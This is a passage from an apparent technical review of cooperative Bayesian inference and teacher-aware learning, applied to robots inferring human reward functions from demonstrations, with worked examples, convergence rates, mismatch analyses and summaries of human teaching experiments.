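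Under the assumptions above, the learner's belief in the true hypothesis converges to 1 in probability if the learner's prior gives that hypothesis positive probability (Theorem 3.5). That is, for any threshold below 1, the chance that the belief exceeds it tends to 1.

### How fast the learner becomes certain

Theorem 3.6 gives the long-run speed of learning, with the learner's confidence measured by the log-odds, log[θ(h)/(1 − θ(h))]. Their expected value, divided by the number of rounds, tends to a constant called the *rate of convergence*.

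To find the rate, consider a learner who is already almost certain of h. Column h then holds nearly all the probability, and since every row has the same total, the teacher uses each datum with probability close to 1/n. A teacher who meant some other hypothesis h′ would use d with a probability proportional to

w(d) = M(d, h′) / M(d, h)

The average evidence per round against h′ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of this distribution from the uniform one. It simplifies to

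log (arithmetic mean of w / geometric mean of w)

SCBI's rate is the smallest of these values over all the wrong hypotheses, because the closest rival takes longest to rule out.

If the learner were wrong to be so confident of h, a helpful teacher would favour the data that fit h worst. The teacher doesn't favour those data, so the learner becomes more confident of h.

In Example A, with h1 as the truth, the two values of w are 1/2 and 3. Their arithmetic mean is 1.75 and their geometric mean is 1.225, so the rate is log(1.429) = 0.357. The rate for h2 is the same. At this rate, the odds against the truth fall by a factor of 1,000 in about 19 rounds.

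For ordinary Bayesian inference, the rate is the smallest divergence between the true hypothesis's column and any other column. In Example A, this rate is 0.335 for h1 and 0.382 for h2, with an average of 0.358. SCBI is therefore faster for h1, slower for h2, and very slightly slower on average.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless present SCBI as more sample-efficient, because it tends to be faster on randomly drawn matrices, though it need not be faster on any particular one. With two data and two hypotheses, SCBI's rate depends only on the cross-product ratio, while the rate of ordinary Bayesian inference also depends on how common each datum is. All four tables below have a cross-product ratio of 6.

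| Column h1 | Column h2 | Ordinary rate, h1 | Ordinary rate, h2 | Ordinary average | SCBI rate, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.710, 0.290 | 0.290, 0.710 | 0.376 | 0.376 | 0.376 | 0.357 |
| 0.8, 0.2 (Example A) | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.335 | 0.382 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| 0.857, 0.143 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.283 | 0.357 | 0.320 | 0.357 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.943, 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.054 | 0.042 | 0.357 |

In the bottom row, an ordinary teacher shows d1 almost every time, whichever hypothesis is true, so the learner waits a long time for useful evidence. An SCBI teacher ends up showing d2 half the time and teaches about eight times as fast. This gain is real if d2 is rare in nature but easy for a teacher to produce. If d2 is rare because it is hard to produce, the faster teaching takes more effort.

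The advantage grows with the number of data. Take two hypotheses and choose each one's column at random, with all possible columns equally likely. The ordinary rate then averages 1 − 1/n, and the SCBI rate can be calculated from the formula above:

| Number of data | Average ordinary rate | Average SCBI rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.85 |

When there are many possible data points, at least one usually fits h far worse than it fits h′. A teacher who meant h′ would repeatedly show that point to a learner who believed h, so its absence soon becomes strong evidence against h′.

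Instead of using SCBI or ordinary inference from M, the agents could scale M once, to uniform totals, and keep that plan for the whole lesson. The teacher would draw every datum from the same column of the scaled table, and the learner would apply Bayes' rule. In Example A this amounts to ordinary inference with the columns in the top row of the table of rates, so its rate is 0.376. For two data and two hypotheses, this fixed plan is always faster in the long run than SCBI. With two hypotheses and many data, its average rate for random columns is close to 1, so SCBI is faster on average. The case for rescaling in every round therefore depends on having a large set of data to choose from.

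Each rescaling also takes computation, though less as the lesson goes on. In Example A, each cycle of row and column normalization multiplies the error near the limit by 0.177 when the learner is undecided. This factor falls to 0.135 at a belief of 0.710 and tends to zero as the learner becomes certain.

### When the teacher has the wrong prior in mind

A wrong prior only delays an ordinary Bayesian learner, as long as it gives the truth some probability. The prior shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, while the evidence grows in proportion to the number of data points.

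An error about the learner's prior does fairly little harm in a single round of cooperative inference, but it can be disastrous over many rounds. An SCBI teacher doesn't observe the learner's belief but calculates it from an assumed prior. After enough rounds, the teacher is convinced that the learner has understood, even if that prior was wrong, and chooses among the data almost uniformly. These choices no longer depend on which hypothesis the teacher means, so they can't inform a learner who hasn't understood.

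Wang and colleagues state in Proposition 5.1 that an SCBI learner still becomes certain of a single hypothesis if the data arrive uniformly at random. The probability that it settles on a given hypothesis equals its belief in that hypothesis when the uniform data began.

As with the earlier learner whose plan matches both totals exactly, the belief stays the same on average because each datum arrives as often as the plan predicts. Some data still change the belief until the learner is certain, so it can settle only at a corner of the simplex, where one hypothesis has probability 1. A learner who gives the truth a probability of 0.3 when the teacher stops informing will end up certain of it 30% of the time.

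In Example A, suppose the teacher means h1 but the learner is nearly certain of h2. The learner expects a teacher who meant h1 to use d1 six times out of seven, but the teacher thinks the learner already knows h1 and uses d1 only half the time. The learner takes this as evidence for h2, and its log-odds in favour of h2 grow by 0.357 per round on average, the same rate at which a correct learner becomes certain of the truth.

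Conjecture 5.3 concerns how often the teacher still succeeds. If the teacher's and learner's priors differ by ε, it puts the chance of success above

1 − ε/θ(h)

where θ(h) is the probability that the teacher's version of the prior gives the true hypothesis. Wang and colleagues base this on simulations and do not prove it.

### How far the conjecture can be checked

A short calculation settles the case of two hypotheses and limits what is possible with more. Let a(h) be the teacher's estimate of the learner's belief in the truth, and let b(h) be the learner's real belief. After datum d, these become a_d(h) and b_d(h). The teacher picks d with probability a_d(h)/(n × a(h)), so the expected value of the new ratio between the two beliefs is

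Σ [a_d(h) / (n a(h))] × [b_d(h) / a_d(h)] = Σ b_d(h) / (n a(h)) = b(h)/a(h)

The ratio of the learner's belief to the teacher's estimate therefore has the same expected value in every round. By Theorem 3.5, the teacher's estimate tends to 1, so the ratio tends to the learner's final belief. The chance of success therefore can't exceed the initial ratio, b(h)/a(h), however many hypotheses there are.

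With two hypotheses, this limit is exact. A learner with a higher prior for h also has a higher belief in h after any datum. A learner who starts below the teacher's estimate therefore stays below it, and the ratio of the learner's belief to that estimate stays between 0 and 1. The ratio ends at 1 if the learner is right and at 0 if the learner is wrong, so the chance of success is exactly the starting ratio, b(h)/a(h). A learner who starts above the teacher's estimate stays above it and always reaches the truth.

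The next table applies this to Example A when the teacher means h1 and assumes an even prior. The last column gives the approximate delay for an ordinary Bayesian learner with the same prior, relative to one with an even prior.

| Learner's real prior for h1 | SCBI learner ends up right | Delay for an ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100% | None |
| 0.4 | 80% | 1 round |
| 0.1 | 20% | 7 rounds |
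| 0.01 | 2% | 14 rounds |

When the learner's prior for the truth is lower than the teacher assumes, the chance of success is exactly 1 − d/p, where p is the teacher's prior for the truth and d is the gap between the teacher's and learner's priors for it. The usual measures of distance between two priors are never smaller than d, so the conjecture is true for two hypotheses, except that "above" may need to be "at least", depending on the measure.

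The argument doesn't extend to three or more hypotheses. If the agents agree about h but disagree about the two others, the learner's belief in h can be higher than the teacher expects after one datum and lower after another. Wang and colleagues did not return to the conjecture in the main text of *Generalized Belief Transport*, and no proof or refutation of the general case seems to have appeared since.

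Even if the conjecture is true, its bound is weak when there are many hypotheses. With a thousand equally likely ones, θ(h) is 0.001, so the bound is uninformative unless the priors differ by less than that. Small differences between the priors can also cause frequent failures. By the calculation above, a learner whose prior for the true hypothesis is half what the teacher assumes will fail at least half the time, even if both priors for it are tiny.

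The effect of the error also depends on its direction. With two hypotheses, a teacher who underestimates the learner's initial belief in the truth never fails, but teaches for longer than necessary. A teacher who is unsure of this belief should therefore assume it is low.

The frozen plan avoids the problem. The agents have to agree on the totals they use for scaling, but these needn't match the learner's real prior. The teacher's choices stay informative for the whole lesson, and any learner who gives the truth a positive prior probability recovers as an ordinary Bayesian would.

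### When the matrices differ

Disagreement about M can cause the same failure, even if both agents start from the same prior. The extreme case is again a learner who has the rows of Example A swapped. In a single round, this pair does only a little worse than guessing. In SCBI, the learner's belief in h1 is always one minus the belief the teacher expects, so as the teacher's estimate approaches certainty, the learner becomes certain of the wrong hypothesis every time.

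In a milder disagreement, the learner agrees about which hypothesis each datum favours but considers the data weaker evidence, with a cross-product ratio of 1.5 against the teacher's 6. The first d1 raises the learner's belief in h1 from 0.5 to only 0.551, while the teacher thinks it has risen to 0.710. The gap widens over the next few rounds, and the teacher's choices become nearly uniform while the learner is still undecided. From then on, the learner's conclusion depends on chance. Its probability of ending up right is a little under two-thirds, according to an approximate calculation.

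An ordinary Bayesian learner tolerates these mistakes better. With enough data, it settles on whichever hypothesis best fits the observed frequencies according to its own table, so a mistaken table does no lasting harm if the right hypothesis still fits best. If the learner's columns are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.727, 0.273), with a ratio of 1.5, it eventually identifies both of the teacher's hypotheses in Example A correctly. It learns slowly, but it keeps getting information from the teacher.

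### Weaker quotas and changing sources

The fixed total of 1/n for each datum causes much of the trouble because it makes a convinced teacher spread choices evenly. In *Generalized Belief Transport*, Wang and colleagues study what happens to the learner when this total is only a target. Their Theorem 10 extends Proposition 5.1 from uniform data to any fixed source whose frequencies the learner knows.

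They then varied w_r, the weight on the data totals, using one random table with five data and five hypotheses. They tested nine values from zero (an ordinary Bayesian learner) to infinity (a fully cooperative one), simulating 400,000 data sequences for each. The Bayesian learner always settled on the hypothesis closest to the source. As w_r rose, the learner settled on other hypotheses more often, until the frequency of each hypothesis matched its prior probability. The change was gradual, so a learner with a small positive weight keeps most of the Bayesian learner's reliability when the source isn't teaching.

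To measure how quickly such learners become certain, Wang and colleagues drew 100 random tables of each size and simulated 1,000 sequences on each, stopping once the learner gave some hypothesis a probability above 0.999. With ten data and ten hypotheses, learners that estimated the data frequencies as they went and had weights of 40 on both totals reached this point within ten observations in about half the sequences. Learners that knew the frequencies from the start took longer. But for a learner with exact totals and known frequencies, Theorem 10 implies that the hypothesis it becomes certain of is a draw from its prior, so the speed at which it becomes certain is not a measure of learning.

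In another experiment, the learner grew greedier during a lesson of ten data points, each one of four possible kinds, with four hypotheses to choose from. A learner that used Bayes' rule for nine steps and then switched to exact transport finished with an average probability of 0.941 on its favourite hypothesis. Two learners that approached exact transport gradually finished at 0.983 and 0.996. These figures again measure confidence, not how often the favourite was right.

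A teacher may also change their mind. In the simulations with a moving source, the average beliefs of both SCBI and Bayesian learners tended to settle. As either kind of learner grows more certain, it needs more evidence to change its mind.

### Learning parameters instead of picking from a list

SCBI has to rescale a table with a column for every hypothesis, so it can't directly teach something like the weights of a neural network, which vary continuously. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues make this criticism in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021) and offer a many-round method that needs no table.

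Their learner holds a single set of parameters ν instead of a belief over hypotheses. In each round, the teacher receives a random batch of examples, perhaps 20, and chooses one. An ordinary learner takes a small step that reduces its error, or *loss*, on the chosen example. The teacher assumes that the learner works this way and picks the example with the highest value of

−η² × (size of the gradient)² + 2η × (learner's current loss − loss at the target)

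Here η is the learner's step size. The first term penalizes examples that would move the learner too far in one step. The second term favours examples that the learner gets wrong but the correct parameters would get right.

The teacher-aware learner also asks why the teacher chose this example from the batch. It models the teacher as picking examples with probability proportional to exp(β × score), where the score is the quantity above with candidate parameters ν in place of the target. It then adjusts ν to make both the example's label and the teacher's choice more probable. Differentiating the logarithm of the choice probability gives an extra step in the direction

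−2ηβ × (loss gradient on the chosen example − average loss gradient over the batch)

where the average weights each example by how likely the teacher was to pick it. The learner therefore fits the chosen example more strongly than usual, and moves away from parameters that would have made the other examples equally good choices.

The teacher reasons about an ordinary learner, the learner reasons about that teacher, and neither goes further. Yuan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the teacher-aware learner improves faster than an ordinary one. Their analysis assumes a convex loss and a model linear in its features, although a neural network may supply those features. They also report an advantage in experiments on regression, classification and inferring rewards from behaviour, including some with human teachers.

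Feedback is the difference that helps most with mismatched beliefs. In each round, the learner sends the teacher the value its current parameters give for every example in the batch, before the model turns that value into a prediction. The teacher and learner can even represent the examples differently. An SCBI teacher would keep calculating an imaginary learner's progress from the wrong prior, but this teacher can tell from the values that the real learner hasn't yet learned the material, and can keep choosing examples that help.

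## What the results guarantee for learning values from demonstrations

We can apply the theory to a robot that learns what a person wants by treating the hypotheses as *reward functions*, which score outcomes by how much the person wants them. The simplest reward function gives a reward for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise. The person is the teacher, the robot is the learner, and the data are the person's actions or *trajectories* (sequences of actions).

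*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Standard methods assume that the person is pursuing the reward and not trying to teach, and a robot that uses them is called a literal robot. The question is how much a robot gains by assuming a cooperative teacher instead, and what must be true of the person for the robot to actually benefit.

### Two goals on a grid

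Wang and colleagues tried SCBI, in which both agents rescale the table before each example, on a grid with three rows and five columns. The goal is either A, in the top left corner, or B, in the top right. The teacher starts in the middle of the bottom row, four moves from each, and can go left, up or right. Each entry of M is the value of the cell a move leads to. That value is the reward at the goal, multiplied by a discount factor γ once for each remaining move.

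Moving up brings the teacher closer to both goals, while moving left brings them closer to A and further from B. With γ = 0.9, and leaving out the factor that all the entries share, the first move looks like this:

| Move | M: A | M: B | Literal teacher of A | Cooperative teacher of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.81 | 0.356 | 0.368 |
| Up | 1 | 1 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Right | 0.81 | 1 | 0.288 | 0.298 |

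The literal teacher divides the first column by its total, 2.81. For the cooperative teacher, normalizing the rows gives (0.552, 0.448), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.448, 0.552). Both columns then add up to 1.5, so scaling is already finished, and dividing by 1.5 gives the teacher's probabilities.

Wang and colleagues point out that the cooperative teacher prefers left to the ambiguous move up. But this teacher also goes right, away from A, slightly more often than the literal teacher does. Because the data totals are uniform, only a third of all moves can be up, so the cooperative teacher has to go both left and right more often.

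They report that SCBI learns faster than ordinary Bayesian inference in this world, but at γ = 0.9 the difference is tiny. After a move left, both learners give A a probability of 0.552. If the teacher then goes up, the ordinary learner stays at 0.552 and the SCBI learner reaches 0.553. (With γ = 0.5, the corresponding figures are 0.80 and 0.85.) The teacher could reach A in four moves, but at the two methods' long-run rates, cutting the odds against A by a factor of 1,000 would take about 470 moves with SCBI and 485 with ordinary inference.

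Wang and colleagues also let the learner's discount factor differ from the teacher's by 0.1 in either direction, and compared the learner's belief after two moves with the teacher's estimate of it. Both methods were robust to the mismatch, but SCBI was less stable. For instance, if the teacher uses 0.9 and the learner uses 0.8, the learner's belief after the moves left and up differs from the teacher's estimate by 0.060 under SCBI and by 0.057 under ordinary inference. Wang and colleagues expect wider boards with more goals to increase SCBI's advantage and reduce the effect of such mismatches.

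### One ambiguous move

The block game is a better test of what cooperation can add, because one of its moves rules out a goal. Suppose the person and the robot each have one block left. The low shape needs both blocks beside the stack, and the tall shape needs one beside it and one on top. The robot's prior for the low shape is b, and the person puts their block beside the stack.

A literal robot assumes that everyone who wants the low shape makes this move, and so does half of everyone who wants the tall one. By Bayes' rule, its belief in the low shape becomes

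b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

With uniform data totals, the transport plan gives each move a total probability of 1/2. For placing the block on top, all of it comes from the tall shape. For placing the block beside the stack, b comes from the low shape and the remaining 1/2 − b from the tall one. After that move, the robot's belief in the low shape is therefore b ÷ 1/2 = 2b, for any b up to 1/2.

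A third method, from Lazarski and Fisac, uses a single round of mutual reasoning. As the person's rationality grows without bound, the robot's belief tends to 1, whatever the prior was.

| Robot | Belief at b = 0.2 | Belief at b = 0.3 | Helps build the low shape if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.4/1.2 = 0.333 | 0.6/1.3 = 0.462 | b is above 1/3 |
| Transport plan, uniform data totals | 0.4 | 0.6 | b is above 1/4 |
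| One-round method, full rationality | 1 | 1 | b is above 0 |

The last column follows from the payoffs, which make it best for the robot to act on whichever shape it thinks more likely.

The transport plan falls short because it fixes how often each move is used, so people who want the tall shape must sometimes make the ambiguous move to fill its quota. If that quota were r instead of 1/2, the robot's belief would be b/r, where b is its prior, and this equals 1 only if r = b. A greedier teacher would not help, because greediness has no effect on a table of zeros and ones.

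The literal robot's problem is more general. Suppose the person's goal has k best actions, a rival goal has m, and the person takes an action that is best for both. Lazarski and Fisac show that even if the robot assumes a perfectly rational person, its belief in the right goal can't rise above

mb / (mb + k(1 − b))

They call this an inference ceiling. In the block game k is 1 and m is 2, which gives 2b/(1 + b) again. When b is below 1/3, a person who wants the low shape can't get it from a literal robot. If they put their block beside the stack, the robot puts its own on top, and if they put theirs on top, the robot puts its own beside the stack, so they get the tall shape either way. Lazarski and Fisac call this robot *incorrigible* because nothing the person can do will correct it.

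### Certainty after one round

To reach its interpretation, Lazarski and Fisac's robot first predicts how a person would act alone. It then predicts how a literal robot would respond to such a person, and which action a helpful person would choose given that response. Finally, it applies Bayes' rule to the helpful person's choices.

In the block game, each correct block earns both parties 1 point and each wrong block costs them 1. Let x be the chance that the literal robot puts its block beside the stack after the person does so, and y the chance that it puts its block on top after the person does so. The person's two options are then worth:

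| Person wants | Block beside the stack | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 2x | −2y |
| Tall shape | 2(1 − x) | 2(1 − y) |

Someone who wants the low shape always does better by placing the block beside the stack. Someone who wants the tall shape does better by placing it on top whenever x is greater than y. This condition holds because the literal robot assigns the tall shape probability 1 after a block on top and a lower probability after a block beside the stack. A block on top therefore comes to signal the tall shape, and a block beside the stack comes to signal the low one.

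This argument works only if the literal robot sometimes makes mistakes. If b is below 1/3 and the literal robot never errs, then x and y are both zero, and a person who wants the tall shape gets it with either move, so they have no reason to prefer one. Lazarski and Fisac therefore give the literal robot its own rationality parameter and keep that parameter finite while the person's grows.

How rational the person has to be depends heavily on the literal robot's rationality. When b = 0.2 and the literal robot's rationality is 1, its value in most of Lazarski and Fisac's plots, the final robot's belief in the low shape is 0.31 if the person's rationality is 1, 0.71 if it is 5 and 0.95 if it is 10. If the literal robot's rationality is 10 instead, the person's has to be about 1,700 for the belief to reach 0.95, because the literal robot errs so rarely that the two moves are worth almost the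 same. I would not expect a real person to act on a preference that weak, so the limiting result is much stronger than anything a robot could count on in practice.

Their main theorem covers any assistance game that meets two conditions:

- **Disjoint signals.** Every goal has at least one best action for the helpful person, and no action is best for two goals.
- **No cost to the task.** After any of these actions, the pair can still achieve the value they would have achieved had the robot known the goal from the start.

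Under these conditions, one round of reasoning gives a pair of strategies that is optimal for the whole game. The first condition means that the person's action identifies the goal, and the second means that the two parties then do as well as a fully informed pair. No strategies can do better, so neither party gains by changing its strategy.

The first condition is very restrictive because it requires a separate action for every goal, so there can't be more goals than actions. When one action is best for several goals, observing it narrows down the possible goals but doesn't identify a single one. Lazarski and Fisac leave this case to later work.

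### What each guarantee assumes

SCBI and the one-round method both come with proofs that the robot ends up certain of the truth. The proofs rest on similar premises:

| Premise | SCBI, over many moves | One-round method |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward is among the hypotheses | Its prior is above zero | Its prior is above zero |
| Rewards are distinguishable | No column of M is a multiple of another | No action is best for two goals |
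| The person teaches as modelled | Picks each move at random from the rescaled column | Always picks a best response to a literal robot |
| Both parties share the table | Tables match up to row and column factors, and the teacher knows the learner's prior | Both predict the same literal behaviour from the same prior |
| Demonstrating costs nothing | Costs don't affect the choice of move | Signalling loses no value |
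| Someone can enumerate the hypotheses | One column for each, rescaled before every move | One calculation for each goal and pair of actions |

### Is the true reward on the list?

If the person wants a third shape that the robot has never considered, and starts by putting a block beside the stack, the one-round robot still becomes certain that the person wants the low shape. Lazarski and Fisac note that a robot would typically lose confidence and decline to act after a move that is unlikely under every goal it considers. That would not help here, because the move looks ordinary.

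This is the normal situation with real values. A reward function usually scores outcomes by a list of features, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the features inevitably miss things the demonstrator cared about. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring why people travel as they do, a learned reward can absorb whatever the model leaves out, including people's beliefs and the constraints they face. For example, a robot with no data on a road closure may infer that a driver who avoids the road dislikes it.

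An ordinary Bayesian learner in this position at least settles on the closest hypothesis, whereas one that enforces exact data totals may not.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Even a complete list contains rewards that no demonstration can separate. Take a reward function r and any function Φ that gives each state a number, and define

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × (expected Φ at the next state)

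Along a trajectory, the amount subtracted at each step cancels the amount added at the next, after discounting, so in the long run every trajectory from the same starting point gains the same total, Φ(start). A person who picks trajectories in proportion to the exponential of each trajectory's reward therefore behaves identically under r and r′, and the two columns of the table are the same. This change to a reward is called *potential shaping*.

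*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem that behaviour in a fixed environment identifies a reward only up to potential shaping, however much data there is. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version for more general spaces, where the reward is also undetermined for anything that never happens under the expert's behaviour. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes that the reward's scale can also be ambiguous, because doubling every reward can look the same as halving the noise in the person's choices.

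*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that one of the rewards that explain the person's behaviour exactly is the logarithm of the probability that they take each action. A robot that inferred this reward would have restated what the person does without learning why they do it.

SCBI's guarantee doesn't hold if r and r′ have identical columns. Mutual reasoning can't restore it, because scaling multiplies whole rows and columns, so proportional columns stay proportional. The ratio of the robot's beliefs in r and r′ therefore never changes. If the two start equally likely, the robot's belief in r can't exceed 1/2, no matter how long the lesson lasts.

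This is harmless while the robot stays in the environment where it learned, because every member of the family implies the same behaviour there and the robot can treat the family as one hypothesis. But the shaping term depends on where each action leads, so r and r′ may imply different behaviour in another house or road network. Demonstrations from several environments help the robot learn something that transfers. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough in where actions lead, what the robot learns will transfer even though the reward remains ambiguous.

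### Do people teach as the models predict?

People change their behaviour when they teach. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) reports two online experiments with 60 participants each. In the first, participants moved to one of three goals on a grid. Half only had to reach the goal, and half had to show a partner where it was. For two of the goals, one way of approaching the goal distinguished it better from the others. Participants who were showing a partner the goal approached it that way on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach it.

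In the second experiment, each of three tile colours could either be safe or lose the participant 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. Participants who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were demonstrating it wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and looped back and forth between colours. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, with no model of teaching, learned the rewards better from the demonstrators' paths than from the other group's.

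A literal robot thus benefits from a person who teaches. Should the robot also assume that the person is teaching? Milli and Dragan proved that this assumption is the riskier one to get wrong. Their theorem ranks the four pairings in any game where both parties receive the same payoff:

1. Teaching person, robot that expects teaching
2. Teaching person, literal robot
3. Literal person, literal robot
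4. Literal person, robot that expects teaching

The proof has three steps. First, the robot that expects teaching is a best response to a person who teaches, so this pairing does at least as well as a person who teaches paired with a literal robot. Second, by definition, a person who teaches does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. Third, the literal robot is a best response to a literal person, so this pairing does at least as well as a literal person paired with a robot that expects teaching.

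In the block game, suppose a fifth of people want the low shape and the robot knows this. A literal robot always helps build the tall shape, because it never gives the low shape a probability above 1/3. The one-round robot treats each move as a signal.

| Robot | Correct if the person teaches | Correct if the person is literal |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 80% | 80% |
| One-round | 100% | 60% |

Here the one-round robot does better on average if more than half of people teach. When the low shape is rarer, more people must teach for that robot to do better. If 70% teach, it does better as long as at least 13% of people want the low shape. If more than a third want it, the two robots act identically.

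In Milli and Dragan's analysis of the tile experiment, only 70.0% of the participants who were asked to teach fitted the teaching model better than the literal one, whereas 89.7% of the others fitted the literal model better. The robot that used the literal model inferred the rewards at least as accurately as the robot that expected teaching, even from people who were trying to teach.

Mixed behaviour explains only part of this result. When Milli and Dragan simulated people who followed the teaching model 70% of the time, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching dropped to 90%, still higher than the literal robot's. Real people must therefore depart from the model in other ways that reduce this robot's accuracy more.

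A more accurate model of people may not solve the problem. Milli and Dragan give an example in which the model that predicts demonstrations better leads to worse inferences about the reward. I think the example proves less than it seems to, because the result depends on an error in the robot's prior. One reward occurs twice as often as the other in their data, but the robot treats them as equally likely. The more accurate model matches the frequency of each demonstration exactly, and the less accurate one leads to better inferences only because its error happens to cancel the error in the prior. With the right prior, the more accurate model also leads to better inferences. Still, a real robot will often have errors in both its prior and its model of people.

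Lazarski and Fisac reply that average accuracy isn't the only thing that matters. They argue that a robot that expects teaching responds more to what the person does, which gives the person more control whether or not the robot's model of them is right. The block game supports this: someone who wants the low shape never gets it from the literal robot when b is 0.2, but always gets it from the one-round robot, even without trying to teach. However, half of the literal people who want the tall shape get the wrong one from the one-round robot. They could avoid this by learning to put the block on top, whereas nobody can learn to get the low shape from the literal robot.

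This argument is good for settings where people use a robot repeatedly and can see what it does. It is weaker when a robot learns from recorded demonstrations, because the person never finds out that the robot misread them. Another weakness is that Lazarski and Fisac support it with a proof and some calculations, while Milli and Dragan's objection rests partly on data from people.

Earlier simulations have the same limitation. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) simulated a person and a robot cooking one of four recipes together, where only the person knew which recipe it was. In their version of the fixed point, the person chooses actions for their effect on the meal and informs the robot only as far as that helps make the meal. For instance, a person who wants soup might wait, because the robot can infer that someone who wanted salad would have added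 spinach.

| Person's rationality | Right recipe, standard method | Right recipe, mutual reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

The gain is large unless the person is very erratic. But the simulated person always behaves exactly as the robot's model predicts, and real people may not. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the field's standard models of human behaviour as misspecified in most applications.

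### Do the person and the robot share a table?

In the grid world, a disagreement about discounting was enough to make the two tables differ. To fill in the table, a robot must guess how the person discounts future rewards, how rational they are, which features they care about and which options they think they have. An error in any of these guesses can change the cross-product ratios, and scaling does not remove such errors.

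Even a shared table may not determine which code the pair will use. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The pair can match the colours or swap them, as long as both parties use the same code. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the best pair of strategies as the one the parties could agree on before the game starts, but say that programming both of them to follow it is infeasible in practice.

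Lazarski and Fisac avoid the ambiguity by always starting from how a person would act alone. Placing the block beside the stack is the only sensible move for someone building the low shape alone, so it naturally signals that shape. The buttons have no such starting point, because neither does anything until the robot interprets it.

### What a demonstration costs

It is often worth giving up some value in order to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, choosing between paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

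Suppose θ is 0.49. If the person simply makes the most valuable items, they make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, guesses 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each item, the two are worth 1.00. The robot concludes that the person values the items about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's demonstration is worth 0.02 less, but the robot's output is worth 4.1 more.

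Making one of each yields a total reward of 51, and making two staples yields 92(1 − θ), so the person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. A literal robot predicts this choice only when θ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour in order to teach.

A simulation also tested this with 500 random reward functions on a grid. The expert went straight to the spot with the highest reward and stayed there, while the teacher visited every area of high reward. Robots learned better from the teacher on all three measures. They learned best when they assumed the person was moderately rational. When they assumed perfect rationality, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the teacher couldn't show the robot which one was correct.

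Neither cooperative inference nor the one-round theorem represents this trade-off, because the transport plan doesn't account for the effort of a move and the theorem covers only games where the best signal carries no penalty. The evidence that people teach by taking detours may have the same limitation. In the tile experiment, safe tiles carried no penalty, so detours over them only took participants more time. Someone demonstrating how to drive or how to operate on a patient can't add detours so freely.

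### Spaces too large to enumerate

All the calculations so far require evaluating each hypothesis separately. Trajectories make the table long as well as wide, since three possible moves give 81 sequences of four moves and 59,049 of ten. Ho and colleagues kept their table manageable by leaving out trajectories that were too long or very improbable under every reward.

Planning adds to the difficulty because the robot has to consider how each action will change its future beliefs. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation needed for an exact solution by an exponential factor, using the fact that the person knows everything relevant. This let them solve larger games, in which the person's best strategy included teaching. Lazarski and Fisac's method takes even less computation,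 with a running time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the numbers of human and robot actions.

The Minecraft building game in *AssistanceZero* is far too large for any of these methods. It has about 10^400 possible goals and a little over 20,000 possible actions, so almost no goal could have its own action, and the one-round theorem can't apply.

The assistant in that game uses a neural network to predict the person's next actions and the rewards, then chooses its own actions by tree search, without ever listing the goals. During training, a model stands in for the person, and the best such models combined imitation of human players with search. On unfamiliar houses, the assistant and a simulated person completed 79.8% of the building, compared with 70.8% for the simulated person alone, and the simulated person needed 158 building actions instead of 200. Real players also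 needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

The assistant showed some behaviors that the theory predicts without anyone programming them. For example, it learned from corrections. When a player broke one block of a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the rest of the extra blocks. No theorem guarantees that it will identify the right house, but it can be useful even if it doesn't, because digging a foundation requires little knowledge of the goal and many houses share the same next step.
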